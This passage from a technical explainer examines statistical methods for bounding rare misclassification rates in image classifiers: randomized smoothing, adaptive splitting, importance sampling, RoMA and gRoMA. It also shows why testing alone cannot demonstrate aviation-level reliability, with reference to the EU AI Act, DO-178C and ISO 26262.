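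Running g also introduces a new kind of failure, because the customer has to estimate the most common label from a finite number of copies, and the procedure abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the guaranteed distance cannot change g's label, but may be able to make the vote close enough to force an abstention.

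Baluta and colleagues also use smoothing to argue for measuring violation rates. Suppose one classifier has no violation very close to the photograph but mislabels most of the wider surroundings, while a second has a violation close by but labels most of the surroundings correctly. The second is easier to attack, but once smoothed it gives the right label and the first does not. The violation rate is therefore a better guide to which classifier to smooth than the distance to the nearest violation.

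On the same network, a bound on the violation rate can hold at larger distances than a guarantee against attack. Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 25 CIFAR-10 pictures with PixelDP, an early form of smoothing that computes a guaranteed distance for each picture. PROVERO returned "Yes" for random noise at five times that distance, with a threshold of 1% and a margin of 1%. Between the two distances, violations are rare among random changes, but there is no guarantee against an attack.

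### Smoothing a commercial vision service

An ordinary classifier is inaccurate on very noisy pictures, so its vote is often too close for a useful guarantee. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training f on noisy pictures, which a customer of a vision service cannot do. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser, a second network that removes noise, in front of the unchanged classifier and uses the two together as f.

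The best denoisers are trained to preserve the classifier's labels as well as the picture's appearance, which normally requires the classifier's weights. For black-box classifiers, Salman and colleagues used other networks as substitutes during training. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that a smoothed ResNet-50 labels correctly with a guarantee at each distance, using the best noise level for that distance.

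| Method | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| Denoiser, black-box access | 48% | 31% | 12% |
| Denoiser, white-box access | 50% | 33% | 14% |
| Classifier trained on noisy pictures | 62% | 52% | 39% |

Lack of access to the weights cost only about two percentage points, far less than being unable to retrain the classifier.

Salman and colleagues then applied the method to the vision services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. They took 100 random ImageNet pictures and sent each service 100 copies of every picture with added noise of σ = 0.25. On all four services, smoothing with a denoiser certified more than smoothing without one. To their knowledge, the method was the first defence with a provable guarantee for such services.

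The small sample kept the guarantees weak. With an allowed error probability of 0.1%, even if all 100 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 93.3%, so the certified distance cannot exceed 0.375. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel picture, that is a change of a quarter of a brightness level per colour value. A thousand copies raise the limit to about 0.62, and the larger sample certified more in a test on Microsoft's service.

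Since then, confidence sequences and sampling in planned stages have reduced the number of copies needed to certify a picture, but the customer must still query the service many times for each answer. Li and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of guarantee incomparable. A bound on the violation rate describes the classifier that the customer uses but allows rare violations, while smoothing rules out all violations within a small distance, but only for a slower and usually less accurate classifier.

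## Very rare failures and system safety targets

A camera running at 30 frames a second sends a classifier 108,000 frames an hour. At a violation rate of 0.1%, the classifier misclassifies an average of 108 of them. This average holds whether or not the errors are independent, because it is the sum of each frame's probability of being misclassified.

The chance of several wrong frames in a row depends on how errors cluster. Suppose a braking system acts only when three consecutive frames agree, so that one or two wrong frames do no harm. If errors are independent, three given frames are all wrong with probability 0.001³, or one in a billion, and this happens about once in 9,300 hours. But errors may come in bursts, for example when low sun dazzles the camera for a second. The same 108 wrong frames an hour then form 3.6 bursts of 30 frames, each long enough to defeat the three-frame rule.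 If the clustering is unknown, the 0.1% bound implies only that runs of three or more wrong frames average at most 36 an hour.

A tester cannot determine how often a classifier gets three frames in a row wrong from a sample of single frames. The tester has to sample whole approaches to a sign or a pedestrian, and count an approach as a violation if it contains three wrong frames in a row. If 2,995 independently drawn approaches contain no violation, the violation rate is at most 0.1% per approach with 95% confidence, however strongly the frames within an approach depend on each other.

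### Why testing alone cannot reach 10⁻⁹ per hour

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set out the classic argument against proving very high reliability by testing. They convert a target for a whole mission into a rate per input:

p ≈ P / (Kt),

where P is the largest acceptable probability of failure during a mission of length t, and K is the number of inputs per unit of time. A system that reads ten inputs a second and may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission can afford a failure rate of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

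The table applies the same conversion to the camera at 30 frames a second. It treats every wrong frame as a system failure and uses the 2017 price of $0.001 per query. The last row corresponds to aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

| Violation rate per frame | Average time between wrong frames | Clean draws for 95% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 seconds | 2,995 | $3 |
| One in a million | 9.3 hours | 3.0 million | $3,000 |
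| One in a billion | 9,300 hours | 3.0 billion | $3 million |
| 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 billion hours | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | $320 billion |

The number of clean draws needed is about 3/θ, so the last row requires 3 billion hours of driving, or 342,000 years. Running more copies of the system in parallel shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies of their example system would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. Testing on stored pictures can be faster than real time, but a cluster labelling a million pictures a second would still need ten years for the last row.

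Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time to the first failure in Butler and Finelli's example falls to 1.3 years. Testing could therefore be feasible for a classifier that makes few decisions, if the tester had enough independent images.

Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating the trend in a program's failure rate as faults are found and fixed. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The trend would be even less reliable for a classifier, because retraining it to correct one error can change its answers to other pictures.

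In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate its reliability rigorously. Littlewood later described the levels of reliability that science can justify as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and if the software changed in that time, the earlier miles might no longer count. At that speed, the American road death rate per hour is about 270 times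 aviation's limit.

### What prior evidence and redundancy can add

The usual reply is that nobody certifies a system on test results alone. An assessor may also have a proof that covers some of the inputs, or the operating record of an earlier product used in a similar way.

Conservative Bayesian inference shows how strong that evidence must be. Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tenth of the limit, and assumes nothing else about it. Reaching 95% confidence in the limit of 10⁻⁹ then takes 830 million hours without a failure instead of 3 billion. An assessor who starts 95% sure needs no testing. Almost all of the confidence therefore has to come from the prior evidence, and the assessor has to justify that prior confidence without counting the same tests twice.

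Redundancy means adding a second safeguard that works when the first one fails. Suppose a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 10,000 hours, and its radar detects 99.9% of the pedestrians that its camera misses. The camera can then miss 1% of pedestrians without exceeding the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and 299 encounters without a camera miss are enough to support a miss rate of at most 1%.

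The radar's 99.9% has to hold for the specific pedestrians the camera misses, and fog or an odd posture might defeat both sensors. Butler and Finelli make this objection to redundant software, arguing that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. In the example, the tester would need 2,995 camera misses, all caught by the radar. If the camera misses 1% of pedestrians, that takes about 300,000 encounters, the same number needed to test the camera and radar together.

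Redundancy therefore lowers the failure rate without reducing the testing needed to demonstrate it. Testing is much shorter in this example because emergencies are rare and the tester can skip the uneventful hours. The tester still needs evidence that emergencies are that rare and that the staged encounters resemble real ones.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Plain sampling spends nearly all its draws on inputs where nothing goes wrong. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use adaptive multilevel splitting instead, which concentrates on inputs that come close to a violation. The method needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels. Let s(x) be the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label, so that x is a violation if s(x) is at least zero. With the settings that Webb and colleagues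 used most, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the picture and rank them by s.
2. Keep the top tenth. The lowest value of s among them becomes the first level.
3. Duplicate the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each one by up to 1,000 random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Set a new level in the same way, and repeat until at least a tenth of the copies are violations.

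Each level multiplies the estimate by one tenth. If 30% of the copies are violations after eight levels, the estimated violation rate is 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or three in a billion. Each level takes about 10 million queries, so estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 90 million. A rate a million times lower needs only 60 million more, because each tenfold decrease in the rate adds one level.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verifier had shown that 172 of 500 properties had violations and the other 328 had none. Splitting classified all 500 correctly in about three seconds each. Plain sampling missed the violations of eight properties even with 10 billion draws. On a CIFAR-100 classifier with about 2 million weights, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough for plain sampling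 to find them.

For rarer violations, there was nothing to compare the estimates with. In one experiment, the method treated a rate as zero only when its estimate fell below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

Such an estimate has no error budget δ. It is provably right on average if the copies at each level are a perfect random sample of all inputs above that level and the scores vary continuously. A limited number of random steps only approximates such a sample, and the tester cannot tell from the output how good the approximation is.

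Suppose that most high-scoring copies lie in a broad region where the score peaks just short of a violation, and that one copy in a million falls in a separate small region where the label changes. The first 10,000 draws have only a 1% chance of including that small region. If they miss it, the survivors gather in the broad region and cannot cross the low scores in between by small steps. The method then returns zero, although 3 million plain draws would have found a violation with 95% probability. Even with 30 repetitions, the number Webb and colleagues used to compute error bars, there is a 74% chance that every run misses the small region and returns the same estimate of zero.

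Splitting is therefore more useful for finding violations than for certifying that they are rare. Any violation it finds is real, even if the sampling is poor. Webb and colleagues also warn that the method suits accidental failures better than attacks, since an attacker may find violations too rare for splitting to detect.

### Sampling where failures are expected

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution chosen to make failures more common, then corrects for the bias by weighting each input. The weight is the input's probability density under the real distribution D divided by its density under the chosen distribution.

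The stop sign whose label changes only beyond 4.9 degrees clockwise has a violation rate of 0.02% when the density of tilts falls linearly to zero at 5 degrees. A tester who suspects large clockwise tilts could draw angles uniformly between 4 and 5 degrees. On average, one draw in ten would then be a violation, and weighting the draws to match D would bring the average back to 0.02%. Estimating the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 1,200 of these draws, compared with 500,000 from D.

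Now suppose the classifier also fails in a band a tenth of a degree wide around 3 degrees anticlockwise. This band has a probability of 0.8%, but the tester never draws from it, so the estimate stays at 0.02%, about a fortieth of the true rate. Repeating the test gives the same answer. Drawing half of the 1,200 angles from D would reveal the band with 99% probability, but this precaution works only for failures common enough for plain sampling to find.

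Sampling a region too rarely causes a different problem. The few draws from that region get enormous weights, and Levy and Katz (2021) point out in *RoMA* that these draws can badly distort the estimate. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it works poorly in many dimensions, and a photograph has 150,528 dimensions.

### Fitting a curve to the scores

RoMA is meant to estimate the rate of rare failures with far fewer queries. It typically draws 1,000 noisy copies of a picture and records the highest score that any wrong label receives on each copy. A violation is a copy on which this score exceeds a limit such as 60%. RoMA fits a normal curve to the scores and estimates the violation rate from the area under the curve above the limit, rather than by counting violations.

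The scores often do not follow a normal distribution. When they do not, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (xᵏ − 1)/k, or with ln x if k is zero. Software chooses k to make the scores as close to normal as possible. If the transformed scores still fail a normality test, RoMA returns no result.

Levy and Katz ran RoMA on a VGG-16 network and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Fewer than 13% of the images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result for 90% of images in one experiment and 82% of runs in another. The average violation rate ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats, which supports their suggestion that engineers could require a separate threshold for each label.

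The normality test, which they also argue makes the results sound, only checks whether the sample clearly departs from a normal curve. Among 1,000 normally distributed scores, the highest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A score with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded lies about 6 standard deviations above the mean, where the tester has no data.

The true tail can be very different. Suppose that 99.9% of noisy copies have normally distributed scores with the limit 6 standard deviations above the mean, while the remaining 0.1% get a wrong label with high confidence. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of the mislabeled copies. RoMA would then probably report a rate of about one in a billion, which is a million times too low.

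Even if the scores are normally distributed, the violation rate remains considerably uncertain because the tester has to estimate their mean and standard deviation. For a limit 6 standard deviations from the mean, 1,000 scores determine the rate only to within a factor of about five. RoMA returns a single figure without this margin of error.

Levy and Perl defend the method by citing tests against exact calculations. For small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's probabilities were within 1% of the exact ones. In a test on a language model with misspelled input, it estimated 94.44% robustness when the true figure was 94.61%, although the scores were not normally distributed. This accuracy is good enough to compare models, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than a threshold of 0.1%.

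*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA from one image to a whole category. It averages RoMA's scores over 100 images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. On a CIFAR-10 network, the robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes (all Airbus A320s). The margin of error was five percentage points, so a score of 99.52% is compatible with a violation rate above 5%.

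Even that margin assumes that robustness scores stay within a narrow range. Hoeffding's inequality needs fixed limits on the values, and robustness scores can lie anywhere from 0 to 100%. With these limits, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of the average of 100 pictures being more than five points too high is at most 61%. Levy and colleagues report a chance below 0.16% for every category because they replaced the limits with five standard deviations on either side of the observed scores. A few very fragile pictures outside the sample would break this assumption. With the 0 to 100% limits, a one-sided margin of five points at 95% confidence requires 600 pictures, and it would still cover only pictures that the network labels correctly without noise.

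### Testing the whole system

A wrong label matters only if it affects what the car or robot does next. One way to account for this is to run the complete system and count failed runs. In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) did this for three simulated systems with neural-network controllers: a car that must climb a hill, a walking robot and a magnetic levitation device. None of the systems used camera images. Each run started from a random state, and a checker tested whether the whole run met the requirement.

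The robot's controller had two layers of 400 neurons, which made it too large for a leading verifier of such systems. Zarei and colleagues needed only 7 to 160 runs on average per check, because their thresholds for the robot were between 2% and 20%. The results are consistent with each other only if they describe failures. On that reading, the robot failed to cover the longer of two distances safely in 12% to 20% of runs.

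Their algorithm recomputes a Clopper-Pearson error probability after every batch of runs and stops once it is small enough. The stated guarantee does not hold under this optional stopping, but it would if the number of runs were fixed in advance.

Counting each run once solves the problem of dependent frames, but the rule of 3/θ still applies, and every change to the controller requires new runs.

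#### Combining perception tests with a model of the vehicle

If engineers already know how the vehicle moves, they can sample only the perception and calculate the rest. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) divide the vehicle's possible states into small tiles. In each tile, they count how often the vision system makes an error of a given size, and compute Clopper-Pearson intervals for these frequencies. The model checker PRISM then finds the lowest probability of success over all frequencies within the intervals.

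In their first case study, a simulated agent steers towards a target whose position it sees through noise. Starting from the far corner, the agent was guaranteed to succeed with a probability of at least 69%. Simulated runs under the training conditions succeeded every time, so the guarantee was very cautious. The guarantee also depended heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, halving the tiles' width raised it from 3.6% to 99.98%.

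In the second case study, a car has to climb a hill while estimating its position from noisy images. Peper and colleagues report a success probability of at least 99.91%, but this bound applies to starting points where the car is already close to the goal and moving at or near full speed.

The 95% confidence behind such results is also doubtful. The printed algorithm divides the 5% error budget among the possible vision errors within a tile, but not among the car's 1,008 tiles. On average, up to about 50 tiles could therefore have a wrong interval. Dividing the budget among all tiles would fix this but widen the intervals.

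*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the size of the perception error instead of its frequency. Conformal prediction sorts the errors from earlier runs and picks a limit that the errors in a new run from the same distribution will stay within with 95% probability. Geng and colleagues set a separate limit for each region of the track, since perception is worse near corners. A verifier then calculates every position the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within these limits. The method covers bursts of errors because the limits apply to whole runs.

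One test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that steers around a corner using laser distance measurements. In the best result, the car stayed at least 21 centimetres from the walls for five seconds, with 95% confidence. The calculation took 211 hours. For the hill-climbing car, which uses camera images, the most precise result took 256 hours.

A failure probability of 5% per five-second run still allows 36 failures per hour of such corners. Lowering it to one in a billion would take about a billion recorded runs, because the limit has to be chosen from the sorted errors of those runs. These methods make a perception test relevant to the vehicle's safety, but they still need a very large number of runs to show that failures are very rare.

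### A proposal to certify AI risk

Levy and Perl argue that AI laws require developers to show that a system is safe without saying how safe. They want a regulator to decide publicly what failure rate is acceptable, just as governments accept some deaths when they set a speed limit. The developer would then test the system with RoMA and gRoMA. Anyone could repeat the test and expose a false certificate, which is harder to do with documents that describe a company's procedures. A material update to the system would require a new test.

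Their example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They divide this risk among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The example contains no measurements, and it has two numerical problems:

- The brake passes if the failure probability per altered image is at most 10⁻⁹, although the limit is per hour. At 30 frames a second, this would allow 108,000 times as many wrong frames as the hourly limit.
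- Levy and Perl propose to calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, this comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Clopper-Pearson needs 4.6 billion, which is still far more than the hundred images per category that gRoMA used.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Their idea of publishing a threshold before the test does not depend on RoMA, however, so a regulator could use it with a less ambitious threshold and a Clopper-Pearson bound.

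### What existing rules ask for

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act lets the provider choose the threshold and does not prescribe a statistical method. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial inputs. A bound on random failures can support the accuracy and robustness requirement, but not the requirement for measures against adversarial inputs.

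The emergency brake is a poor example for the Act because most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 9 and 15, do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety legislation. The EU must still take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for these vehicles.

In aviation, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to the catastrophic failure of an aircraft function. The software standard DO-178C requires stricter development and checking for more critical software, and regulators do not ask developers to demonstrate the limit by testing the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason for giving no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data: they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The European aviation regulator's 2024 concept paper on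 machine learning also relies largely on controlling the development process, which it calls "learning assurance".

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

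Car makers follow two main safety standards. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, down to 10⁻⁸ per hour at the strictest level, but not for software errors. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misinterprets its surroundings, for example by failing to detect a pedestrian in a camera image. Under ISO 21448, the developer defines an acceptable level of risk and a target for the tests, and no single number applies to all vehicles. A bound on a classifier's violation rate can contribute to the evidence that the risk is acceptable if the developer also shows how often a wrong label leads to an accident.
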